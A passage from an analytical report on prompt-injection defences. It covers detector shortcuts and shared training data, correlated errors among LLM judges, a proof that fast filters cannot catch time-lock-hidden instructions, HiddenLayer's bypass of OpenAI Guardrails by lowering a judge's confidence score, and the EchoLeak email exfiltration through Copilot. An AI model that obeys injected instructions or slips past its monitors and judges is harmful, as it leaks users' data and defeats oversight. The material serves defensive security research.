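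Developers can also deliberately train a detector on altered text, as they did with *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a small guard model for injections and jailbreaks. Its training covered eight kinds of alteration. Its evaluation also covered eight, but five were also in the training, and the three new ones were upper case, lower case and informal rewriting. Such a test gives little information about alterations the developers did not think of.

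Normalisation does nothing about changes of wording. It also leaves TokenBreak's alterations in place, because the added letters are ordinary ones.

The model has to receive the same normalised text as the detector. Deleting an invisible character that splits a word restores the word, so the detector can recognise it. But attackers can also write a whole instruction in invisible characters, which some models can read. Deleting those characters removes the instruction, so the detector receives a harmless email and passes it. If the system then gives the model the original email, the model still receives the instruction. Microsoft recommends normalising email before an AI assistant processes it.

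Using one normaliser for the whole stack also makes every detector depend on the same table. If that table lacks a look-alike character, they all receive the altered word.

Layers that use other kinds of evidence can avoid this. Microsoft tracked the phishing campaign with the split words from 9 February 2026, when messages containing the invisible characters rose from about 21,000 a day to more than 1.3 million. Other layers, including checks on links and sender reputation, flagged over 99% of the messages without having to detect those characters. Microsoft is describing its own product, but its explanation is plausible, because an invisible character in a word does not change who sent the email. The campaign was also bulk mail from hundreds of disposable domains, which gave reputation checks much more evidence than one altered CV from an ordinary account would.

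Microsoft's mail filter can also take a picture of a message and extract the visible words. This recovers words split by invisible characters, because they look whole in the picture, but it would miss an instruction written entirely in those characters. A rule that looks for invisible characters could catch both, since they are rare in legitimate mail. But the first version of Microsoft's rule also flagged messages containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters.

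### Filters with less computing power than the model

Normalisation works because undoing these alterations takes almost no computation. Ball, Gluch and colleagues consider the opposite case in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), where only the protected model has enough computing power to uncover the instruction. They prove that for some models, no filter can tell adversarial prompts from innocent ones if it runs significantly faster than the model.

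Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In one kind of puzzle, the solver has to calculate:

r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two large primes, p and q, and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. A solver who doesn't know the primes has to start with r and square t times in a row. Extra processors do not help because each step depends on the previous result. Whoever made the puzzle knows p and q, and can shorten the calculation by replacing the enormous exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

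The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction, using the solution to a puzzle as the key, and the result looks like random digits. A program that writes innocent prompts needs random digits to choose among possible next words. If the attacker supplies the encrypted digits instead, the program produces a fluent prompt that looks innocent. The model in the proof can recover the digits from the prompt, solve the puzzle, decrypt the instruction and carry it out. A much faster filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot detect that the prompt contains a hidden instruction.

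The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers have good reason to believe but have not proved. It also assumes that there are many possible innocent prompts and that the filter has much less running time than the model. The filter's developers may query the model during training, but the filter does not have full access to the model's internal workings when in use. The most important limitation is that the proof constructs a special model that looks for hidden puzzles and solves them, so it does not show that anyone could attack an existing assistant in this way.

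Ball and colleagues accept that their model behaves in a contrived way, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts. Their reply is a fair warning against claiming that a small filter can protect every model, but it includes no estimate of how often real filters fail. The failures Hackett and colleagues found also differ in kind, because a conversion that takes little compute can reverse many of the character-level alterations.

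Encoded prompts, which take some work to decode, may be a closer practical parallel. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports tests in which Llama Prompt Guard 2 did worse on these prompts than its predecessor, though the classifiers did not all fail in the same way.

If the theorem's assumptions hold, adding more small detectors does not help, because several fast filters together still amount to one fast filter. A filter that cannot tell hidden attacks from innocent prompts rejects both at practically the same rate. If a deployer tolerates a false refusal rate of 1% from each filter, each one catches about 1% of the hidden attacks. By the joint-miss bounds, ten such filters together miss at least about 90% of the attacks, even if no two ever catch the same prompt.

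Ball and colleagues extend the result to sanitizers, assuming that a sufficiently robust way to watermark text exists. They also construct a case in which harmful outputs get past an output filter that runs longer than the model. The main theorem does not cover an input filter with as much computing power as the model. But the developer would then have to make sure that the filter was safe, and Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with a trustworthy filter that powerful would still use the untrusted model.

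## Detectors trained on the same attack data

What a detector flags depends on its training examples. A team usually starts from a base model such as Microsoft's DeBERTa, which has learned general patterns of text, and adds a final layer that turns the model's internal representation of a text into a score. The team then supplies thousands of texts labelled malicious or benign, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the model's numerical weights to bring the scores closer to the labels.

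Training rewards a detector for using any feature that separates the malicious examples from the benign ones, even if that feature has nothing to do with attacks. If the malicious examples come from a hacking contest and the benign ones from an archive of business email, a detector can do well by recognising the layout of an email. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. Two teams working independently can build detectors that rely on the same shortcut if they train on the same examples.

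Public datasets make shortcuts easy to learn. Fomin (2026) collected 18 of them for *When Benchmarks Lie* and merged two that were nearly alike. Of the resulting datasets, six contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so any clue to which of these 11 a prompt came from also reveals its label. A simple classifier could use a language model's internal features to identify a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time.

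### What developers disclose

The table below shows what is public about several widely used detectors. It draws on Protect AI's pages for *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection* (v1) and *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, Meta's pages for *Prompt Guard 86M* and *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, and *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024), which describes a detector later renamed PIGuard.

| Detector | Base model | Training data |
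|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v1 | DeBERTa-v3 | 12 public datasets named, including the HackAPrompt contest and Lakera's Gandalf game |
| Protect AI v2 | DeBERTa-v3 | 22 public datasets, of which 7 named and 15 undisclosed; the company's own injections, undisclosed |
| Meta Prompt Guard 1 | Multilingual DeBERTa | Public datasets, names undisclosed; synthetic injections and test attacks, undisclosed |
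| Meta Prompt Guard 2 | Multilingual DeBERTa (86M version) or DeBERTa-xsmall (22M version) | As for Prompt Guard 1, but expanded |
| InjecGuard | DeBERTa-v3 | 20 public datasets and some generated examples, all published |
| Lakera Guard | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

Every public base model in the table belongs to the DeBERTa family. Shared training data is much harder to establish. The datasets that Protect AI names for the two versions of its detector have no entry in common, although the 15 undisclosed ones may overlap with the earlier list. When a user named timesler asked in *Details of training dataset(s)* what the company had used for v2, it replied that it balances transparency with confidentiality. Outsiders can therefore suspect that competing detectors share attack data, but can rarely measure how much.

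Some detectors are versions of the same model. HikmaAI (2026) distributes Protect AI v2 in a compressed format, with no retraining, so running it alongside the original would add almost no protection. astoreyai's *NSPL DeBERTa Prompt Injection Detector v1* is Protect AI v2 after 56 seconds of further training on 546 prompts.

Shared data can also affect layers of different types. Munirathinam (2026) reviewed open-source tools in *Beyond Pattern Matching* and found that they combine handwritten pattern rules, trained classifiers and searches for similar past attacks. If a developer builds all three from the same collection of known attacks, an attack unlike any in it may get past all of them.

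### Trigger words and the InjecGuard study

Li and Liu showed that several detectors react more to particular words than to what the writer is asking for. In one example, a programmer asks whether it is safe to ignore a warning in code. Protect AI v2 gave the word "ignore" most of its attention (a measure of how strongly the model draws on each word) and classified the question as an injection.

To test this systematically, Li and Liu built a benchmark called NotInject. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, then calculated for each word w:

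Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w)

R_b is the word's rank in the harmless collection and R_m is its rank among the attacks, with the most frequent word ranked 1. A large difference means the word is much more prominent in attacks. A language model and three human reviewers removed irrelevant words, and Li and Liu then used the same model to write harmless sentences containing the remaining words. NotInject contains 339 of these sentences, a third with one trigger word, a third with two and a third with three.

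They compared the results with accuracy on other harmless text and on attacks from two existing benchmarks, PINT and BIPIA. BIPIA's attacks are indirect injections in material such as emails, tables and answers about code.

| Detector | Correct on NotInject | Correct on other harmless text | Correct on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fmops | 5.60% | 34.63% | 93.50% |
| Deepset | 5.31% | 34.06% | 91.50% |
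| Meta Prompt Guard 1 | 0.88% | 26.82% | 97.10% |
| Protect AI v2 | 56.64% | 86.20% | 48.60% |
| Lakera Guard | 87.61% | 90.89% | 53.19% |
| InjecGuard | 87.32% | 85.74% | 77.39% |

Li and Liu describe Protect AI v2's score of 56.64% on NotInject as close to random guessing. That comparison understates how badly the detector did, because every sentence in NotInject is harmless and a detector that approved everything would score 100%.

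The table also implies that at least 299 of the 339 sentences (88%) set off false alarms in all three detectors, since Fmops accepted only 19, Deepset 18 and Prompt Guard 3. If the detectors had raised false alarms independently at these rates, the figure would have been about 89%. The trigger words therefore fooled each detector often enough to explain the overlap without any correlation between their errors. All three also flagged roughly two thirds or more of ordinary harmless text, so trigger words explain only some of their false alarms. Meta has since dropped the separate "injection" label from Prompt Guard because it found the label too broad to be useful.

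InjecGuard's remedy relies on the fact that a single word or word fragment cannot be an injection on its own. Li and Liu trained a detector in the usual way, gave it every token in its vocabulary one at a time, and noted which ones it classified as attacks. They then generated 1,000 harmless sentences containing those tokens, added the sentences to the training data, and retrained the detector from scratch. Accuracy rose from 64.31% to 87.32% on NotInject and from 75.95% to 77.39% on attacks. A more conventional method of suppressing shortcuts achieved almost the same result on NotInject but cut accuracy on attacks to 65.53%.

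Before applying the remedy, Li and Liu made the shortcut worse by adding 435 generated examples to cover neglected formats such as spreadsheets and log files. The detector then caught more attacks, but its accuracy on NotInject fell from 75.22% to 64.31%. Adding attacks to training data without matching harmless examples can strengthen the association between certain words and the malicious label.

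The remedy did not work on all harmless text. A different Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran PIGuard on the data an assistant's tools return during ordinary tasks. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of these harmless outputs, including a message confirming a password change, and would have interrupted 59.8% of the tasks.

### One shortcut, two kinds of error

NotInject measures false alarms, but the same shortcut can also cause misses. The final layer of a detector adds up weighted evidence, which a toy version with two features can illustrate:

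score = −1 + 3t − 3o

Here t is 1 if an email contains a trigger word and o is 1 if it contains phrases typical of office correspondence. Each is otherwise 0, and the detector flags any email with a score above zero. A colleague's harmless request to ignore an earlier message scores 2 if it has no office phrases, so the detector flags it. A candidate's hidden instruction that avoids trigger words scores −1 and gets through. An instruction with a trigger word also scores −1 if the candidate surrounds it with office phrases.

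A second team's detector might compute the score −2 + 5t − 4o. Its weights all differ from the first detector's, but it gives the same verdict for every combination of t and o. The correlation φ between the two detectors' misses would be 1, even though neither team copied the other. Real detectors use far more features, so they would agree less completely. NotInject alone cannot show how often detectors that share false alarms also miss the same attacks.

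### EchoGram

In *EchoGram*, Schulz and Yeung (2025) of HiddenLayer, the company behind TokenBreak, looked for short sequences that occur much more often in one class of training data than in the other. Adding such a sequence to an attack can make a detector classify it as harmless. Other sequences can make a detector flag harmless text, and an attacker could use them to overwhelm a security team with false alarms. Many of the sequences are meaningless, so they are not supposed to stop the protected model from following the attack. Schulz and Yeung illustrate this with one prompt on GPT-4o.

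A sequence could defeat a whole stack if every detector's training data had the same imbalance. EchoGram does not establish how common that is. Schulz and Yeung give examples from five models: an older HiddenLayer classifier, a commercial classifier, an open-source injection classifier and two sizes of Qwen3Guard, a model that judges whether content is harmful. They do not report how many detectors they tested in all or how often the technique succeeded.

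Schulz and Yeung demonstrate transfer only between the two sizes of Qwen3Guard. Some sequences found on the 0.6-billion-parameter version also affected the 4-billion-parameter version, which suggests that a larger model is not enough to remove the weakness. But both models come from the same developer and family. Schulz and Yeung assert that an attacker could reuse a sequence across different companies' products, but give no count of such cases. HiddenLayer sells security products that compete with the guardrails it criticises. The examples make the mechanism credible, but how much it matters for a stack of detectors from several vendors is still unknown.

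### Testing on datasets left out of training

Shortcuts can go unnoticed because developers often test a detector on held-out examples from the datasets they trained it on, where the same shortcuts still work. A stricter test is to train the detector on all the datasets except one, then test it on that one.

Fomin tested classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. He measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt; random guessing gives 0.5. With ordinary testing, classifiers built on four different models scored between 0.996 and 0.999. When he left whole datasets out of training, they scored between 0.829 and 0.920, a drop of 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

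The fall in accuracy varied widely between datasets. It was 20.1 points for Mosscap, a large collection of attempts to extract a password, and 25.4 points for Jayavibhav, a mixed collection, but only 1.2 points for SafeGuard. These comparisons are approximate because Fomin used different samples of each dataset for the two tests. He works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, though the classifiers that did badly here were his own.

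Fomin does not attribute the whole drop to shortcuts. He found that 14 of one classifier's 50 most influential features were shortcuts, but removing them changed its AUC by only 0.1 points because other features compensated. Seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on particular datasets also failed to close the gap.

Testing a detector on a dataset left out of training is demanding only if that dataset differs from the training data. Protect AI reports that v2 caught 99.94% of attacks in its usual evaluation and 99.74% in 20,000 prompts from datasets it had not trained on. Overall accuracy fell from 99.93% to 95.25%, so most of the loss came from false alarms. When other researchers ran v2, it caught 84.15% of Hackett and colleagues' unaltered injections, 48.60% of the attacks in Li and Liu's test and 8.0% of Fomin's indirect injections. In 2025, Meta also tested Prompt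 Guard 2 on datasets left out of training, and the larger version caught 97.5% of the English jailbreaks at a setting that flagged 1% of harmless prompts.

Liu tested 15 released detectors at a comparable setting on BIPIA and two benchmarks of assistants that use tools, AgentDojo and τ-bench. For AgentDojo and τ-bench, he collected each tool's output with and without an injection. The table shows the share of injections that six of the detectors caught when Liu set each to flag 1% of harmless texts.

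| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Protect AI v1 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 23.3% |
| Protect AI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

At these settings, PIGuard and both Protect AI detectors together would catch at most 3.3% of the AgentDojo injections, even if no two caught the same one. At their default settings, PIGuard caught 73.1% and Protect AI v2 caught 58.6%, but each also flagged a fifth of the harmless outputs.

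PIGuard succeeds on BIPIA because its published training data includes 1,116 complete BIPIA examples. Liu tested it only on attack strings from the half of BIPIA absent from that data, but those strings came from the same source as the training examples and appeared in the same kinds of document.

PIGuard had also seen 53 of the 62 attack strings that Liu planted in τ-bench, though only as short prompts. It caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those strings and 55.8% of the outputs containing the nine it had not seen. Familiar attack wording apparently gave no advantage inside an unfamiliar kind of document, but nine strings is a small sample, and they may have been easier to detect than the others. Horizon-Labs performed best on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found no attack text from either in five public datasets that its training drew on. Its training data included injections planted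 in documents and tool outputs.

A deployer checking detectors for overlap should compare more than the attack strings used to train them. Two detectors trained on entirely different strings may still have the same gap if all their training examples were short chat prompts. Liu found that nearly every detector missed most injections that ask the model to do a harmless task unrelated to the user's request. PIGuard caught 93% of these and Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, but no other approach in the comparison exceeded 20%. Any two of the other approaches combined would still miss at least 60%.

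Layers that use different evidence can still complement each other on unfamiliar data. One of Munirathinam's detectors, which looks for changes in writing style, had a perfect score on his own synthetic benchmark but caught none of the 30 injections in a new set of 50 business documents. A stack that combined it with pattern rules and a detector that matches sequences of similar words caught 22. Munirathinam built both the tool and the test, so this is modest evidence.

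### The fragile-features account of transfer

Research on image classifiers offers a more general reason why an input made to defeat one model might defeat another. Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that models rely on features which really do predict the right answer but which an attacker can easily change. Let y be +1 for an attack and −1 for a harmless text, and let f(x) be the value of some feature of text x. The feature is useful if, on average, it has the same sign as the label:

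E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is also fragile if the attacker's worst permitted change δ to each text reverses this:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] < 0

In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered images very slightly so that a classifier mistook them for another class, then labelled them with that wrong class. The images looked mislabelled to a person, but a new classifier trained only on them did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled images. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns typical of the other class. Those patterns help any model trained on similar data to classify images, so an alteration that exploits them can transfer to other models.

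In the same year, Demontis and colleagues described when transfer should be strong, in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* Suppose an attacker makes a small change of size ε in the direction that most increases one model's error. To a first approximation, the error L of a second model then increases by:

ε · ‖∇L‖ · cos θ

The term ‖∇L‖ measures how sensitive the second model is to small changes, and θ is the angle between the directions that most increase the two models' errors. If both models rely on the same fragile features, the angle is small and the attack transfers well. At 90 degrees, the attack has no effect on the second model. An attacker has to change text by whole characters or words, so the formula is only a rough guide to attacks on injection detectors.

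Some evidence from language models fits this account. When Fomin removed the patterns that best identified a prompt's dataset, detection accuracy fell by 1.75 percentage points, whereas removing the same number of random patterns had almost no effect. This suggests that some features tied to particular datasets also help detect attacks. The sequences that affected both sizes of Qwen3Guard also fit this account, as does Hackett and colleagues' finding that an open detector's word rankings gave attackers a small advantage against Azure Prompt Shield.

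But if training on the same data reliably gave detectors the same fragile features, that advantage should probably have been larger. Fomin's classifiers also varied widely despite sharing training data. When he left out InjecAgent, a dataset of injections in tool outputs, the classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of its attacks and the one built on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Two classifiers that read different layers of one larger Llama model caught 28.7% and 64.8%.

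Many joint misses may come from gaps in the training data rather than from a fragile feature. A detector that has never encountered an injection inside a database record, or one in a particular encoding, may have learned nothing that applies to it. An attacker can get past two such detectors with an ordinary injection, without having to transfer a carefully optimised alteration.

### Separating the data from the base model

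Detectors built on the same base model can make different errors. PIGuard and Protect AI v2 both use DeBERTa-v3, but PIGuard caught 95.1% of the BIPIA attacks and Protect AI v2 caught 0.7%. Fomin found that Protect AI v2 missed most indirect injections, while a Deepset detector with the same base caught nearly all of them but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

Developers also trained these products in different ways, which can matter as much as the data. Meta kept the same base model for the larger version of Prompt Guard 2, but the share of jailbreaks it caught at the 1% setting rose from 21.2% to 97.5%. Meta attributes the increase to a new training objective that penalises overconfident verdicts on harmless prompts. Comparing finished products therefore cannot isolate the effect of shared data.

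An experimenter could isolate it by training four kinds of pair, with the training method and the amount of data held constant.

| Pair of detectors | Base model | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| A | Same | Same, with different random starting points |
| B | Same | No overlap |
| C | Different | Same |
| D | Different | No overlap |

If the joint miss rate is lower for B than for A, sharing data contributes to shared misses. If it is lower for C than for A, sharing a base model contributes. If the detectors in D still miss the same attacks more often than independence predicts, that would suggest that some attacks are harder to detect than others or that the detectors share something else, such as general text that both base models learned from. The experimenter would have to give both detectors in a pair the same prompts, set them to the same false-alarm rate and allow for any difference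 in their individual miss rates. The experiment would also need several pairs of each kind, because one pair could be unusual.

The datasets in B and D would also have to differ in more than their strings. The two halves of BIPIA share no attacks, but PIGuard did almost as well on the unseen half as on all of it. An experimenter who treated such halves as separate data would underestimate the effect of shared training.

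To measure transfer under attack, the experimenter would then optimise inputs against one detector in each pair and count how many also defeat the other. To test EchoGram's explanation, the experimenter would also add balanced examples of a troublesome sequence to one detector's training data and retrain it. If the imbalance is the cause, the sequence should stop working on that detector but still work on an otherwise identical one. Li and Liu did a similar retraining, but they measured its effect on each kind of error in one detector and did not count the attacks that two detectors both missed.

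## A judge built on the kind of model it protects: OpenAI Guardrails

A developer can set up an LLM judge by writing instructions, without training it on attacks that could teach it shortcuts. However, the judge and the assistant it protects are the same kind of program, often from the same company, so they may share weaknesses.

OpenAI released a set of such judges on 6 October 2025 as part of Guardrails, an open-source framework for checking a language model's inputs and outputs. According to Malwarebytes' *Researchers break OpenAI guardrails* (2025), Guardrails came with AgentKit, a toolkit for building agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Four days later, in *Same Model, Different Hat* (2025), McCauley and Schulz of HiddenLayer published a way to bypass Guardrails. They list 11 checks in the framework, seven of which use a language model. Those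 seven look for jailbreaks, injections, off-topic requests, invented facts and text unsuitable for a workplace, or apply the developer's own instructions. The other four cover personal data, links and harmful content.

### How a judge's answer becomes a block

The jailbreak judge reads the user's latest message and up to ten recent turns of the conversation. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* defines a jailbreak broadly enough to include direct injections that try to override the developer's instructions. OpenAI leaves harmful requests made in plain words to a separate moderation check, and the judge is not supposed to flag them.

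OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* explains that the injection judge works at two points. Before the assistant uses a tool, the judge compares the planned action with the user's goal. After the tool runs, the judge checks whether the result fits the request. If a recruiter asks for a summary of a CV and the assistant tries to send an invitation, the judge should flag the invitation as unrelated.

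Each judge returns a verdict and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Guardrails blocks something only if the score reaches a threshold, which is 0.7 in the recommended settings. At that setting, an email that the judge labels malicious with a confidence of 0.65 gets through. OpenAI suggests a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9 to reduce false alarms, or one nearer 0.6 to catch subtler attempts. When the injection judge blocks an action or a tool's result, the agent continues without that action or result by default, but a developer can make the whole run stop instead.

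The judge writes the confidence score as part of its answer, so anything that influences the answer can influence the score. The judge has no more built-in separation between instructions and data than the assistant has. A candidate could therefore put two messages in one CV, one telling the assistant to send an invitation and another telling any judge that the CV is safe, and each message would only have to work on the model it was written for.

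### HiddenLayer's two demonstrations

McCauley and Schulz used the recommended settings, with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. They first tried a jailbreak prompt requesting instructions related to a biological weapon. The judge classified it as an attack with 95% confidence, and Guardrails blocked it. They then added text aimed at the judge, which lowered its reported confidence to just below the 0.7 threshold. Guardrails let the prompt through, and the protected model produced the harmful instructions. When they lowered the threshold to 0.6, Guardrails blocked the same prompt, which suggests that the judge still classified it as an attack, but with less confidence.

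In the other demonstration, a user asked an assistant to summarise a web page. The page contained an indirect injection, an instruction to send a secret from the conversation to an outside address. The judge again caught the original version with 95% confidence but missed a version with added text, and the assistant tried to send the secret.

Two successes prove that one text can get past both the judge and the model. McCauley and Schulz do not report how many attempts they needed or how often the method works, so nobody can calculate a miss rate, a joint miss rate or φ from their results. An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success, but these two give a developer little basis for choosing the safer of two judges.

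In both demonstrations, Guardrails blocked a version of the attack because its judge recognised it, although the protected model apparently would have followed it. Similarity alone did not make the two models fail on the same text, and the attacker had to add something for the judge. McCauley and Schulz also did not try a judge from another company, so their demonstrations support the claim that an attacker can inject a judge that reads untrusted text, but do not show that the judge failed because it resembled the protected model. OpenAI's example code uses GPT-5 as the protected model, so the judge and the protected model need not be the same model.

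HiddenLayer's advice to add independent layers of defence is also an argument for the security products it sells.

### OpenAI's later tests

Neither Malwarebytes nor Hackread's *OpenAI’s Guardrails Can Be Bypassed by Simple Prompt Injection Attack* reported a reply from OpenAI. In a December 2023 guide that Malwarebytes quotes, OpenAI had already warned developers that language models used as guardrails are as vulnerable as the models they check.

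By March 2026, OpenAI had replaced the benchmark for its injection judge but kept the same default model and threshold. The original benchmark had 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of which contained an action or result that the judge should flag. The default model caught 98.6% of those conversations at a setting that flagged 1% of the harmless ones. The later edition of OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* reports that the same model catches 0% on the new benchmark at that setting.

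The drop looks worse than it is. The new benchmark has 1,486 conversations that the judge should flag but only 97 harmless ones, so a single false alarm puts the false-alarm rate above 1%. The zero means only that at least one harmless conversation received the judge's highest score. OpenAI's other figures imply that the judge could catch at least 95% of the bad conversations with two false alarms. However, 949 of the bad conversations come from AgentDojo and use one standard attack, which targets the assistant and not the judge, so a good score would not show that OpenAI had fixed the weakness HiddenLayer found.

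The jailbreak benchmark includes about 2,000 harmless conversations, so its results at the 1% setting are more meaningful. At that setting, GPT-4.1 caught every jailbreak, while GPT-4.1 mini, the default, caught none. The smaller model had to flag about 3% of harmless conversations to catch 90% of the jailbreaks. So two judges from the same developer can differ greatly on attacks that are not aimed at them.

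### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

A judge can approve an injected email without following any instructions in it. Suppose the CV comes with a forged note in which the hiring manager approves the candidate. The assistant and the judge may both treat the note as genuine for the same reason, although it contains no message for the judge. Judges also make such errors when nobody is attacking them. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* reports that judges with customisable instructions still have difficulty detecting faulty tool calls.

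*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. It used two public leaderboards. Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and one run by Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong on a Helm question, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face the figures were 42% and 13%.

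Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. If two Helm models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts that their agreement would be 13.5 points higher, compared with about 2 points for sharing a company.

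This measure shows how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. A developer can't use it to find out how often a judge and an assistant fail together. A judge that decides between "safe" and "unsafe" can give only one wrong answer to each question, so two such judges always agree when both are wrong.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions, which is close to the recruiter's task, and compared the models' ratings with their own. In the regression, the correlation between two models' errors is about 0.65 for models of average accuracy from different companies. Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings, which they acknowledge are subjective. If a human rates a CV too harshly, every model that rates it fairly appears to make the same error.

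Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option. Chance agreement is that probability for two independent models with the same accuracies. For example, two yes/no judges that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of cases by chance, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. If they agree on 91% instead, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of cases. For yes/no judges with equal error rates, κ equals the φ between their errors.

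Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without access to the correct answers. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. This held after controlling for the judged model's accuracy, with partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. A large Qwen model accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). In a set of 130 models, they also found that more capable models made more similar errors, even when they compared only models from different developers. They caution that these correlations do not establish a cause.

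The trend appears in newer models too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked judges to pick the better of two responses and calculated the correlation between their errors. The table gives results for 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark for judges.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Average correlation between errors | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
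| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 91.5% |

The three judges from different companies made the same errors at 7.7 times the rate that independence predicts. Across all six frontier models, the correlation averaged 0.42 for judges from different companies and 0.40 for the three from Google. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open one was only 0.07.

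When Hossain and colleagues adjusted the correlations between frontier models' errors for the difficulty of each pair, the correlations barely changed on RewardBench. But they estimated difficulty using the small open models, whose errors hardly correlate with those of frontier models, so this adjustment could not have removed much. Wrong labels in the benchmark may also raise the correlations. If 4% of the labels were wrong and two judges each erred independently on another 4% of pairs, each judge would appear about 92% accurate and their errors would have a correlation of 0.46. Nobody has shown that so many of the labels are wrong, but even a small number of bad labels can make accurate judges seem to fail together.

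Other measurements from 2026 vary widely. *The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)* reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. *Response drift across frontier large language models (2026)* reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors across 62 tasks, but an average of 0.90 among a group of weaker models. The correlation evidently depends on the task as well as the models. The finding closest to the guardrail case comes from an audit by Kuai and colleagues. *Three Ceilings (2026)* reports that judges in this audit over-approved more often when their behaviour was more closely tied to that of the model they assessed.

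These studies measure ordinary mistakes, not whether judges obey the same injected text. The section on pattern rules and model judges reports how judges from different vendors performed on agents' actions.

### Remedies for obeying and for misjudging

The most direct way to stop a judge from following instructions in untrusted text is to withhold that text. Before the assistant sends an invitation, the judge could receive only the recruiter's request, the name of the tool and the recipient's address. The developer would have to leave out both the CV and the wording of the invitation, because the assistant may have copied the attacker's text into the invitation. However, a judge that cannot see the CV cannot assess whether the candidate is qualified. Withholding untrusted text also cannot work for the check on a tool's results, because that text is what the judge has to assess.

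A narrower decision gives injected text less to influence. In HiddenLayer's jailbreak demonstration, the judge apparently still classified the prompt as an attack, so a system that blocked on the verdict alone would have stopped it. Blocking this way would cause more false alarms, however, and text that can lower a score may also be able to change a verdict. A narrow question could also reduce misjudgement, because it is easier to check whether an address appears in the recruiter's request than whether an email is safe. Ordinary code can check for the address without a language model.

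Rules of this sort have to check the actions that cause the damage. Guardrails includes a filter that can restrict links to approved sites, and instructions on a web page would not change what it allows. But OpenAI applies only the injection judge to individual tool calls and runs its other checks on the agent's overall input and output, so the link filter would not have examined the request that carried the secret in HiddenLayer's demonstration.

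A judge built on another company's model still reads the attacker's text. The attacker may need to write a different message, but Fortune (2025) reports that injections developed on open models sometimes work on proprietary ones. Results from Hossain and colleagues suggest that changing the vendor does little to prevent misjudgement if the new judge is equally capable.

Adding a weaker judge could work better than adding a second frontier judge. In the two-layer formula, two frontier judges that each err on 8% of cases, with a correlation of 0.56, are both wrong on 4.8%. A frontier judge and a small open one that errs on 34%, with a correlation of 0.07, are both wrong on about 3.6%. These rates come from judges choosing between responses, so they illustrate the trade-off but do not predict how many attacks would get through. The small judge would also block many harmless emails if it could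 block an email on its own.

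## Classifier, sanitizer and output restriction in Microsoft 365 Copilot: the EchoLeak flaw

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the employee's emails, files and chats and passing what it finds to a language model. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security discovered a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, that let an outsider steal data through Copilot by sending the employee a single email. The email got past three defences: a classifier, a check that removes links from answers, and a restriction on what the browser loads. These defences differ from each other far more than two detectors or two judges do.

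The outsider sends the email. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, the search retrieves the email along with internal documents. The model follows the email's instructions, picks out sensitive information and adds it to a web address in its answer. The answer presents the address as that of an image, so the employee's browser requests it automatically, which sends the information to the outsider. The employee does not have to open the email or click on anything.

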